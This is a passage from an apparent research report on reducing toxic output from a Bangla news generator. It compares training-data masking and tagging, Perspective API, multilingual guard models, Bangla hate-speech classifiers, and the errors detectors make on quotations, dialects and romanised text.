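A developer doesn't have to delete a flagged text. One alternative is masking, which keeps the text but stops the model from learning to write the harmful words. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, do this during pretraining. In its simplest form, the loss becomes

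L = −Σ mᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 for a harmful token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the harmful token when it predicts the words that follow. In "The strikers are dogs, said the minister, who later apologised", it would learn to write the apology but get no reward for "dogs". Wang and colleagues report that their models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it.

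Tagging keeps the whole text and adds a label. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes two versions, one attaching a toxicity score to each training text and the other a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. When the model is used, the software supplies the label for harmless text. The paper reports reductions in toxicity probability of 54% and 61%. Li and colleagues tried both versions on their own small models. Average toxicity fell by about half on one set of prompts but by only 9% and 3% on the prompts of Gehman and colleagues, so the benefit evidently depends a lot on the test.

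For Key2Text, the label could be an extra keyword that the software always adds. The three options would then compare as follows.

| Option | What the model learns from a flagged text | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Nothing | The whole text |
| Masking | Everything except the flagged words | A few words |
| Tagging | Everything, under a warning label | A wrong label |

Masking has a clear advantage over dropping when most alarms are false, as they would be with a word list. But it requires a filter that identifies the harmful words, which a word list does automatically and a classifier that scores whole sentences doesn't. A hateful sentence made of polite words also has no obvious word to mask. Tagging works with any filter, although too many wrong labels would teach the model to avoid writing about rape trials whenever it is given the harmless label. No published test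 seems to compare masking, dropping and tagging on a news generator in a language like Bangla.

None of these options removes the insults that the base model learned in pretraining or stops the model from copying a slur that a user enters as a keyword. With every option, the abusive texts that the filter misses also stay in the data as ordinary examples or, if the developer uses tagging, as examples of harmless writing.

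## Which detectors exist for low-resource languages, and how accurate are they?

Cleaning the training data cannot remove every risk, so a developer may also want a detector to check the generator's output. For Bangla, the best-documented detectors are classifiers trained on YouTube comments. The most accurate ones assign about 74% of comments to the correct category out of six. Nobody seems to have tested them on newspaper prose or generated text.

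### How the share of harmful text changes a score

Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision depends on how common harmful texts are, so the same detector can get very different F1 scores on different collections. The table shows this for a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. For comparison, it also gives the F1 score for flagging every text.

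| Harmful texts in the collection | Precision | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 31% | 44% | 18% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Test collections tend to resemble the top rows of this table, because researchers need plenty of harmful examples. A news generator's output is probably closer to the bottom rows. If one Key2Text sentence in 1,000 were harmful, this detector would raise about 250 false alarms for every harmful sentence it caught. To raise only one, it would have to flag 0.08% of harmless sentences instead of 20%.

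### Perspective and its closure

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and major publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It covers 18 languages, including Hindi and Indonesian but not Bangla, Sinhala, Tagalog or Swahili. It also omits Turkish, which has far more digital text than most of these languages.

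Official support for a language does not guarantee good results. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and sorted them by purpose.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline for comparison with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
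| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of the tool itself | 18 |

Hartmann and colleagues object most strongly to using the same tool for both filtering and evaluation. Suppose Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic. A developer who filters training data with it deletes text in that dialect, so the model rarely learns to write it. Perspective then gives the model a good score for avoiding the dialect, so the evaluation doesn't reveal the original mistake.

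Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public log of changes, which is why scores for the same prompts could shift so much between studies. Researchers often used Perspective for things it was not designed to measure. On tweets from the US Congress, its best F1 score for political incivility was 0.33 across all the thresholds researchers tried. On tweets meant to represent an ordinary day on Twitter, it detected hate speech very poorly, though better than academic models did. The Twitter result is especially discouraging for checking a generator's output, because most of that text is also harmless.

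Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It stopped accepting access requests in February 2026, so a new team could not have used Perspective this autumn, even for a supported language.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective and saved its scores for 5.9 million texts. The datasets include the prompts of Gehman and colleagues and of Jain and colleagues. The archive contains the scores and an identifier for each text, but users have to get the texts from the original datasets. It lists datasets in Hindi and Indonesian but none specifically in Bangla. A developer can use it to compare a new detector with Perspective on these texts, but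 not to score new ones.

Hartmann and colleagues find problems with the alternatives. Detoxify, the most widely used open detector, covers only seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name, so its scores could also shift.

### Guard models

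Most guard models are built for chatbots and check the user's request, the reply or both. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) made PolyGuard, one of the broader guard models, by fine-tuning general language models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. These include Hindi and Thai but not Bangla.

About 1.47 million of PolyGuard's training examples are machine translations of an English dataset, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. AI models assigned the safety categories, and each translation kept the label of its English original. The 29,000 test examples are also translations, so a good score in Hindi shows that PolyGuard can judge English material translated into Hindi, but not that it can recognise an insult that exists only in Hindi.

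Human annotators checked 50 examples per language. They agreed only moderately on which texts were harmful, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched their verdict on the original, so translation seems to have kept the harmful meaning.

Kumar and colleagues also tested PolyGuard on RTP-LX, the collection of prompts that translators adapted for their own cultures. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The smallest PolyGuard model has 0.5 billion parameters.

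| Detector | Unsafe replies, PolyGuard's own test | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 74.1 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion | 66.8 | 92.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.7 | 48.5 | 44.9 |
| DuoGuard | 38.0 | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| Aegis | not tested | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Google moderation | not tested | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| Perspective | not tested | 97.1 | 82.0 |

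DuoGuard and the small PolyGuard do very well in English and much worse in other languages. This matters to small teams, who are the most likely to choose a small guard model. Perspective's 97.1% in English may overstate its performance, because the RTP-LX prompts came from a collection that Gehman and colleagues assembled using Perspective's own scores.

Three very different detectors all scored exactly 83.21%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A detector that flagged every text would get this score if 71% of the texts were toxic, but the repeated score could also be a copying error. Either way, the ranking in the other languages is not very reliable.

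A guard model can also perform poorly in a language it is listed as supporting. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of Polish, lists eight languages for Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, including Thai. But when Kumar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on toxic Thai tweets, it caught only 11.5%, while Aegis caught 67.3%. Language is only part of the explanation, since Llama Guard 3 also caught just 27.2% of the toxic texts in a standard collection of online comments. It is designed to detect dangerous requests and replies, so it can miss the many comments that are merely rude.

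Several teams have built guard models around local material instead of relying on translated English. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the results:

- CultureGuard's developers had language models write culturally adapted examples, and native speakers checked them. The model trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. It did better outside English than models trained on plain translations, and it also worked to some extent in languages it had not trained on.
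- SEALGuard covers nine languages of Southeast Asia and improved on Llama Guard's rate of stopping harmful prompts by 48%. If the test prompts came from the same collection as its training data, some of this advantage is just familiarity.
- LionGuard 2 is a small classifier for Singapore, including the local mixture of English with other languages. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks.
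- ConsistentGuard trained on only 1,000 examples and still did better than larger classifiers. It writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

ConsistentGuard is perhaps the most encouraging example for a language like Sinhala, because it was trained on 1,000 examples, a number that a small group of native speakers could label in a few days. But it started from an already capable model, and the result may not carry over to a language in which the starting model performs poorly.

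The format of Key2Text's output is a further difficulty. A developer could submit each sentence to PolyGuard as if a user had written it, since PolyGuard can judge a message without a reply. But Kumar and colleagues suspect that PolyGuard is weaker on short texts, because other detectors beat it on two collections of short prompts, and Key2Text's sentences are short too. Developers can give Llama Guard their own written definition of harm. They could tell it, for example, to ignore insults that a sentence attributes to somebody else, but it might not follow such a policy in Bangla. Newer guard models such as Qwen3Guard and CREST also need testing in Bangla before anyone relies on them, however many languages they list.

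### Bangla classifiers and their training data

Bangla has more labelled data than many low-resource languages. *LLM-Based Multi-Task Bangla Hate Speech Detection* (Hasan, Alam and colleagues, 2025) lists five existing datasets and adds a new one, BanglaMultiHate. One of the five, described in *BanTH* (2024), covers Bangla typed in Latin letters, which researchers have studied little.

| Dataset | Texts | Kind of text | Source |
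|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaMultiHate | 50,746 | Comments in Bangla script | YouTube |
| BD-SHS | 50,281 | Comments | Social media |
| BanTH | 37,350 | Bangla in Latin letters | YouTube |
| Bengali Tweets | 10,000 | Code-mixed | Twitter |
| BIDWESH | 9,183 | Regional dialects | Social media |
| TB-OLID | 5,000 | Latin letters, code-mixed | Facebook |

All six datasets come from social media, and none contains newspaper articles or language model output. A classifier trained on them therefore learns how people write when they are angry online. The datasets include few harmless sentences with violent words, such as "The court sentenced the man for threatening to burn down the temple".

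BanglaMultiHate is the closest to news, because its comments appeared under videos from Somoy TV, a Bangladeshi news channel. Most have 20 words or fewer, about the length of a Key2Text sentence. The team removed comments in Latin letters, so a classifier trained on this dataset alone may not recognise insults written that way.

Three native speakers labelled each comment by type, severity and target. The types were as follows.

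| Type | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28,603 | 56.4% |
| Abusive | 11,637 | 22.9% |
| Political hate | 6,021 | 11.9% |
| Profane | 3,382 | 6.7% |
| Religious hate | 933 | 1.8% |
| Sexism | 170 | 0.3% |

Only religious hate and sexism clearly fit the usual definition of hate speech, and together they make up about 2% of the data. Most "political hate" does not fit it, because a political party is not a protected group. The data has no separate category for sexual content.

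### The 2025 competition

The best public comparison of Bangla detectors is a competition held at a workshop on Bangla language processing in December 2025. *Overview of BLP-2025 Task 1* (Hasan, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Teams trained their systems on 35,522 comments from BanglaMultiHate and predicted the labels of another 10,200. The table compares the winners with a baseline that always predicts the most common label.

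| Task | Best system | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hate | 73.6% | 56.4% |
| Target of hate | 73.6% | 59.7% |
| Type, severity and target | 73.9% | 60.7% |

The competition used micro-F1, a version of F1 that adds up the errors over all categories before calculating precision and recall. When every comment gets exactly one label, each mistake is a false alarm for one category and a miss for another, so precision and recall are equal and micro-F1 is the share of comments with the right label. The winner therefore got the type wrong for about one comment in four.

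The best score on the combined task, 73.9%, is slightly higher even though the task looks harder, apparently because the score averages the accuracy of the three labels. The trivial system gets 56.4% for type, 66.0% for severity and 59.7% for target, which average to its published combined score of 60.7%. So the winner did not necessarily get all three labels right for 73.9% of comments.

The competition counts labelling an abusive comment as profane as an error, but that error would not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether a sentence is harmful. Accuracy on this simpler question must therefore be at least 73.6% and is probably a good deal higher, but the published tables do not include it.

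People also disagree about these labels. The annotators' agreement on type was 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. If the winning system used the labels about as often as the annotators did, its agreement with the final labels would be roughly 0.57 on a similar scale. There is room for improvement, but less than the 26% error rate suggests.

The competition provides almost no evidence of how well systems detect hate speech in the narrow sense. The test set contains 179 comments with religious hate and 29 with sexism. A system that missed every one of them would lose at most two percentage points, less than the gap between first and fifteenth place. With only 122 sexist comments in the training data, any system is unlikely to have learned to recognise sexism well. Scores for each category would show how well the systems detect each kind of hate speech, and a developer should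 calculate them before relying on any of these systems.

Hasan and colleagues report that the top systems combined several models, usually including BanglaBERT. The winner on type combined BanglaBERT with four multilingual models. A team that used BanglaBERT alone, with paraphrased comments as extra training data, came 20th with 70.3%. Another team tried BanglaHateBERT, a model made specifically for abusive Bangla, alongside BanglaBERT and BanglaT5. It came 18th with 70.7%, so the specialised model gave no obvious advantage.

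The first- and tenth-place systems are about 0.9 points apart, which is also the margin of error for a single system on the 10,200 test comments. A small team would lose little by choosing the simplest system in the top ten.

Results for related languages are similar, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. *Hate Speech and Offensive Content Detection in Indo-Aryan Languages* (2023) reports F1 scores of 0.67 for Bangla and 0.71 for Assamese from a multilingual BERT model. The paper comes from an earlier competition that also included Sinhala, Gujarati and Bodo.

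### Asking a language model

A developer can also describe the categories to a general language model and ask it to label each text. This needs no training data, but small models do it badly in Bangla. Hasan and colleagues tested Llama with 3 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion. Without examples or further training, neither did better than always giving the most common label. Both did worse than a support vector machine, a much older classifier that works from counts of short sequences and runs on an ordinary laptop.

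Language models do much better with examples or fine-tuning. One team in the competition showed a model examples from all six categories and took a majority vote over several rounds, which gave 67.6% on type. Another team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, added lists of typical words for each category to its instructions, and reached 73.3%, well within the margin of error of the winner. In the later version of their paper, Hasan, Alam and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that fine-tuned language models perform about as well as BanglaBERT. BanglaBERT is still the better choice for most small teams because it is much smaller.

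These results do not apply to the frontier models of late 2026, which are far more capable than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Dan and colleagues warn that language models used as detectors can misjudge local norms and can be poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence does not match their accuracy. That is a reason to test a frontier model in Bangla before deciding whether to use it. The competition's test set is public, so anyone with access to such a model could run this test in an afternoon. But the labels are public too, and a recent model may have been trained on them, so a few hundred newly labelled sentences would be a fairer test.

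### Translating into English first

English has the best toxicity classifiers, so another option is to translate each text into English and classify the translation. This might have helped with the Hindi insult that Perspective missed, since Perspective detected the English version.

Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested this approach in 17 languages, including Amharic, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu but not Bangla. They used ten human-labelled datasets, nearly all from social media and online comments. For each language, they compared the best combination of translation system and English classifier with the best classifier run on the original text.

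They measured the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Unlike F1, the AUC does not depend on how common toxic texts are, so it is a better guide to how a detector would rank a generator's output.

| Classifier that read the original text | Languages where translation did better |
|---|---|
| Trained on other data | 13 of 16 |
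| Trained on other data, same classifier for both versions | 12 of 16 |
| Trained on data from the same collection | 3 of 7 |

The comparison behind the first result favours translation, because Bell and colleagues chose the best of more than a dozen combinations of translator and English classifier. For a language like Tamil, only one general multilingual classifier was available for the original text. But translation still did better in 12 languages when they used the same classifier on the original and translated text, so the advantage is probably real. It mostly disappears where somebody has already trained a classifier on the right kind of text.

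Translation also helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems, so the languages that most need help benefited least. Lemofouet and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe the study as showing that translation always does better in most low-resource languages. They also report that LionGuard 2's developers found that adding naively translated training data made their classifier worse.

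Key2Text falls between the two situations that Bell and colleagues tested. Bangla has its own classifiers, but they were trained on comments, not newspaper prose, so the results for unfamiliar data, which favour translation, are more relevant. But a classifier trained on 35,000 Bangla comments should be harder to beat than the general multilingual models that translation outperformed in many of these languages. For a generator whose output resembled YouTube comments, the Bangla classifier would be the obvious choice.

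Chatbots can also refuse to translate toxic text, which is a serious fault in a toxicity detector. Bell and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning the model on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. It also raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of data, but sometimes lowered it in low-resource ones. A dedicated translation system, such as the one from No Language Left Behind, avoids this problem because it is not trained to refuse. Any translator can still add or remove an insult by mistake, as Costa-jussà and colleagues found.

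Bell and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to judge the toxicity of text in the original language. In six of seven low-resource languages, it was less accurate than toxic-bert, an older English classifier, was on translations. Llama also did not match toxic-bert overall when it judged the English translations. Toxic-bert is small and free to download.

### Choosing a detector

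For Bangla, the two most promising detectors are an English classifier applied to translated text and BanglaBERT fine-tuned on BanglaMultiHate. They probably make different mistakes, so any sentence that either one flags is worth showing to a native speaker. A developer should first test both on a few hundred sentences from the generator, because none of the scores below was measured on such text.

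| Detector | Languages | Access | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 18, not Bangla | No new users; ends 31 December 2026 | F1 of 97% in English and 82% in other languages on RTP-LX |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 17, including Hindi and Thai, not Bangla | Developers announced an open licence (ODC-BY) | F1 of 74% on translated chatbot replies |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8, including Hindi and Thai, not Bangla | Downloadable model | F1 of 66% on the same replies, but caught only 11.5% of toxic Thai tweets |
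| BanglaBERT, fine-tuned | Bangla in Bangla script | Public data; the developer has to train it | 70% accuracy on six types of comment, or 74% combined with other models |
| Llama, 8 billion, fine-tuned | Bangla in Bangla script | Public data; needs a larger graphics card | 73% accuracy on the same comments |
| Small language model without examples | Any it can read | Downloadable models | No better than always giving the most common label in Bangla |
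| Translation and an English classifier | Any with good translation | Free, downloadable models | Beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages; not tested in Bangla |

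## What do detectors miss or wrongly flag in these languages?

Detectors make far more mistakes on ordinary text than their scores on research datasets suggest. They miss insults written in dialect, in Latin letters or in polite words, and they wrongly flag sentences that quote an insult or just name a minority. These false alarms are a particular problem for news generators because newspapers quote insults and name minorities every day.

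### Ordinary posts

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on a random sample of all tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

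Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, up to five popular open classifiers per language, and two language models from 2024 with 8 billion parameters. They scored each detector by average precision, which means sorting the texts from the detector's highest score to its lowest and averaging the precision at each hateful text. If the only two hateful texts rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%.

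The detectors' mean average precision was 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop is because hateful texts are rarer among the random tweets, and a detector that guesses at random gets an average precision equal to the share of hateful texts. The table shows the best detector's result for the samples with a published share of hateful tweets.

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Best average precision |
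|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| English | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that detection is worse in non-European languages, where the best detectors averaged 9.3%, than in European ones, where they averaged 23.1%. But French (37.7%) and Spanish (34.1%) account for most of that gap. Detectors did no better in English than in Arabic (10.2%), and slightly worse than in Indonesian. They scored lowest in Turkish, at 6.5%. Some of these figures are unreliable because the Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets.

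The Nigerian result is the most encouraging for a small team because a local classifier clearly beat a global one. An open classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, while Perspective scored 8.6%. The local classifier had an advantage, because Tonneau and colleagues based their labelling guidelines partly on the ones behind its training data.

Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much a human reviewer would have to read. Reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 70% to 90%, except in Turkish, where it would catch 40%. If detectors ranked generated news equally well, a team with 100,000 outputs would have to read 10,000 of them to find most of the hate speech.

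About a third of the 50 highest-ranked tweets in the study were offensive but not hateful. Counting these as hate speech is an error, but it would hardly matter to a developer who wants to block a generator's abusive slang as well as its hate speech.

### Negation, sarcasm and implied hate

Functional tests show which kinds of sentence cause the errors. Each test is a set of short sentences that all check one ability, such as telling "I hate women" from "I hate pizza" (*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, 2023). *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides 34 such tests in ten languages. The detectors in HateDay averaged 87.2% on these sentences, so a good result on functional tests does not predict good results on ordinary posts.

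*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains similar tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers corrected machine translations of 655 English sentence patterns, and local experts chose the groups and slurs to insert. The team tested 12 language models. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, had F1 scores from 80.2% in Thai to 89.0% in Indonesian. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored from 59.5% in Tagalog to 72.4% in Vietnamese. Tagalog had the lowest average score across the 12 models, at about 67%.

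Most models recognised open threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on counter-speech, which repeats or refers to a hateful statement to condemn it. The paper's abstract describes slang as the hardest category, but scores in the detailed results were lowest for counter-speech. The models also did poorly on negated hate, and on sentences that name a group in one clause and attack it in the next.

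Negation matters for Key2Text because BanglaT5 can get a "not" wrong. A detector that checks only for the insult would classify "The strikers are dogs" and "The strikers are not dogs" the same way.

Hateful posts can also contain no hateful words. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) collected about 200 Bangla posts, most from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and a few synthetic. One reads "You're such a great patriot!" followed by a laughing emoji, which turns the compliment into political mockery. BanglaBERT's F1 score was 91.4% on the usual research datasets, 75.3% on these posts and 63.4% on the implicit hate among them.

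The fall is probably real, but the sample had only 60 implicitly hateful posts. Because 65% of all the posts were hateful, a detector that flagged every post would get an F1 score of 79% for the hateful class. If the published figure is also an F1 score for the hateful class, BanglaBERT did worse than that. Translating emojis into words raised the score on implicit hate from 0.63 to 0.75, but this would not help with newspaper prose, which rarely contains emojis.

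### Regional dialects

*BIDWESH* (2025) covers the dialects of Chittagong, Noakhali and Barishal. Its developers translated the texts by hand from the standard Bangla of BD-SHS. In one comment that calls somebody the child of a dog, "of the dog" is *kukurer* in the standard version but *kuttar* in all three dialect versions, so a word list containing only the standard forms would miss the dialect insult.

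A dataset made by translation won't contain insults that exist only in a dialect. *BanglaDial-Abuse* (2026) is another collection of abusive dialect text, but its purpose is to identify which dialect a text is in. Identifying the dialect could help a developer check whether a detector performs worse in Chittagong's dialect than in Barishal's.

### Latin letters and mixed languages

Many Bangla speakers type their language in Latin letters, and most detectors trained on Bangla script fail on this text. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in *BanglaShield* on 2,049 chatbot prompts, each in three versions: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each detector labelled safe.

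| Detector | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models (average) | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The last row is the team's own classifier, which has 237 million parameters and was trained on all three versions. Its miss rates look unrealistically low. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test, 576 are product complaints that the team built from templates, so a classifier can do very well just by learning to recognise a customer complaint. Its 78.3% accuracy on the LinguaSafe prompts, which are a mix of safe and unsafe, is a better guide. The six language models, which include GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are much less capable than the best current models.

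Kabir and colleagues also trained their classifier on one script at a time. When trained only on Bangla script, it had a macro-F1 of 87.2% on Bangla script and 39.4% on Latin letters. When trained only on Latin letters, it had a macro-F1 of 80.2% on Latin letters and 44.7% on Bangla script. BanglaMultiHate excludes comments in Latin letters, so a developer who fine-tunes BanglaBERT on it should expect a similar failure on those comments.

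Detectors seem to handle romanised text better after training on labelled examples in Latin letters. *BanTH* reports that BanglaBERT reached a macro-F1 of 76.5% after fine-tuning on romanised YouTube comments. A version first trained on 243,000 more romanised texts reached 77.1%, and the best model reached 77.4%. GPT-4o reached at most 70.7% without fine-tuning. BanTH's comments came from real users, while a language model produced the Latin-letter prompts in BanglaShield, so BanTH is better evidence of how detectors handle people's actual spelling.

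In romanised Bangla, unfamiliar spelling is a likelier cause of such failures than the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Researchers often blame the tokeniser because it splits rare words into fragments that carry little meaning, and Dan and colleagues warn that spelling variants and mixed scripts make this worse. But in *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), Llama 3.1 splits romanised Bangla less than Bangla script (0.40 tokens per character against 1.25), yet models did worse on the romanised text. Fragmentation may still hurt detection in Bangla script, where Llama averages more than one token per character.

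Results for neighbouring languages are mixed. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) adds six multilingual tests to a set of Hindi functional tests, and every model did very poorly on them. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models gave more stable, though not necessarily more accurate, verdicts on Urdu in Latin letters than on Urdu in its own script. The paper calls this result suggestive because it rests on one dataset per condition.

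For Key2Text, Latin letters matter mainly when a user types a slur in them as a keyword.

### Quoted harm

Philosophers distinguish between using a word, as someone does when insulting strikers, and mentioning it, as a reporter does when quoting the insult. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors can tell the difference. They paired hateful English statements with expert-written rebuttals and measured how often each detector labelled the rebuttals hateful.

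| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 mistook a mention of hateful language for a use 20% of the time when asked directly which one a text contained. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of the others. This supports the idea that confusing mention with use causes many of the false alarms.

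GPT-4 flagged replies with quotation marks more often (28.6%) than replies without them (7.2%). The difference may be due to chance, because 28.6% could be just two of seven replies with quotation marks.

When Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step, false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current frontier model may need less help.

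Even a moderate error rate on quotations can make a news detector's false alarms far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose that, of 100,000 generated sentences, 1,000 quote an insult and 10 are truly harmful. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of the quotations raises 200 false alarms from them alone, against at most 10 correct ones. If it wrongly flags 1.6% of them, it raises 16 false alarms.

The study covers only English. The closest thing to a replication in other languages is the pair of counter-speech tests in SEAHateCheck. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on local social media posts, which raised their scores on these tests in several languages. Many still scored below chance, flagging more than half of the harmless sentences. Tonneau and colleagues also found many mentions of hate speech among the neutral tweets that detectors ranked as most likely to be hateful, such as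 a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

Neither kind of evidence comes from newspapers. News may be harder for detectors because a reporter usually quotes a hateful statement without comment, whereas counter-speech openly disagrees with it. In the misinformation part of their study, Gligorić and colleagues found fewer false alarms when the disagreement was strong. A developer could easily check this by running a few hundred court reports through a Bangla detector and counting how many it flags.

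### Minorities, reclaimed words and German

Some detectors treat the name of a minority as a sign of abuse because it often appears in abusive training examples. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later systems have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies that defended Jews and 0.8% of those that defended migrants. In a Bangla news generator, this kind of error could block routine reports about Hindu festivals or Rohingya camps.

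Reclaimed words, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself, cause similar trouble. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective flagged them too often. The detector receives a single text and no information about who wrote it, so it cannot tell a friendly use from an attack.

A detector's scores can also be skewed for a whole language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) compared Perspective's scores for Twitter conversations and for random Wikipedia summaries in several languages. German scored higher than any other language on both. German Wikipedia summaries are unlikely to be ruder than those in other languages, so the fault almost certainly lies in the tool. Such a bias could easily go unnoticed in a language with less data and less official support from Perspective than German has. A cut-off of 0.5 could also correspond to a different level of toxicity in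 every language.

### Faulty labels and missing targets

Detectors learn from labelled examples, and some of the labels are doubtful. Tisha and colleagues print samples from the datasets they used. One dataset labels a travel advisory for British citizens visiting Bangladesh as "hate speech". Another, BD-SHS, gives the same label to "We demand justice for those Razakars", which could come from a report on a war crimes trial. If they copied these samples correctly, a classifier trained on the data would learn to flag ordinary news.

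Datasets also focus on some victims and neglect others. Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups covered by research datasets with the groups people actually attacked on Twitter. Detectors did much better where the two matched (a correlation of 0.76 across 12 samples), but the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. The main omission was political hate, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German. In the Indian sample, 41% of the hate was religious, and some of it concerned caste, which a list of American categories would leave out.

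Translating English material has similar limits. Most of the unsafe prompts in BanglaShield come from datasets translated or adapted from English, but one source, BanglaSafe, draws on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Language models responded appropriately to 53.9% of the BanglaSafe prompts, compared with 68% to 83% of prompts from the other sources.

The labels usually reflect the views of very few people. When three annotators vote, a text that all three call hateful gets the same label as one that only two call hateful, so the classifier never learns which cases are disputed. In HateDay, the hateful tweets that detectors missed were more likely than other hateful tweets to have divided the annotators, so some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements.

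In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) tried to involve more of the community. Their collection of tweets covers 15 African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Somali. For each language, native speakers labelled the tweets and another native speaker led the work. To find search terms for some of the languages, the team asked social media influencers to have their followers submit abusive words anonymously.

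*Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it in Hausa returned mostly harmless tweets. The team therefore had annotators pick out likely abuse before the main labelling began. They also published every annotator's individual labels so other researchers can study the disagreements.

The method still left a shortage of annotators and examples. Seven of the 15 languages had only three annotators in total. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. The Zulu data contain just 147 hateful tweets, which is too few to train a dependable hate speech classifier, though testing on them could reveal a very bad one.

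Research on language model safety as a whole has the same imbalance. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and, according to Lemofouet and colleagues, found a persistent and growing language gap. Lemofouet and colleagues add that this and other earlier reviews tend to group African languages together as "low-resource", which hides differences in insults and available data between languages such as Hausa and Zulu.

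### The case against wider detection

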